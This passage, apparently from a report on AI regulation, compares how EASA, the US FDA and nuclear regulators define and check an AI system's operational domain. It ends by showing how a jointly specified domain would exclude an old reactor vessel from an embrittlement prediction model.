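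In a 2026 discussion paper for other aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, and lists performance monitoring among the requirements. Defining that domain is difficult, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives limited guidance on how to translate assumptions about a whole system into an operational design domain for its neural networks.

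EASA is now turning its guidelines into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and it describes the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported that the consultation was to last three months and that a second proposal was planned for 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

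The US Food and Drug Administration puts more emphasis on intended use. In its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices with AI, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the patients and settings a device is for, and to show that their test data represent them. It also encourages plans for monitoring performance after the device is on sale. These recommendations apply to the device as a whole and do not require the software to check each patient against its training data.

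Nuclear guidance on AI is more general still. In September 2024, the American, Canadian and British regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications, but these created no new requirements. The NRC's older guide on embrittlement is stricter in one respect, because engineers have to compare each reactor vessel with the permitted ranges and supply data if it falls outside them.

A written domain can serve as a check on every prediction if it describes the inputs jointly. An ODD for the embrittlement ensemble that only listed a separate range for each input would include the old vessel. Adding the condition that fluence divided by flux must not exceed the longest exposure time in the data would exclude the vessel, and a computer could check this condition for every prediction.
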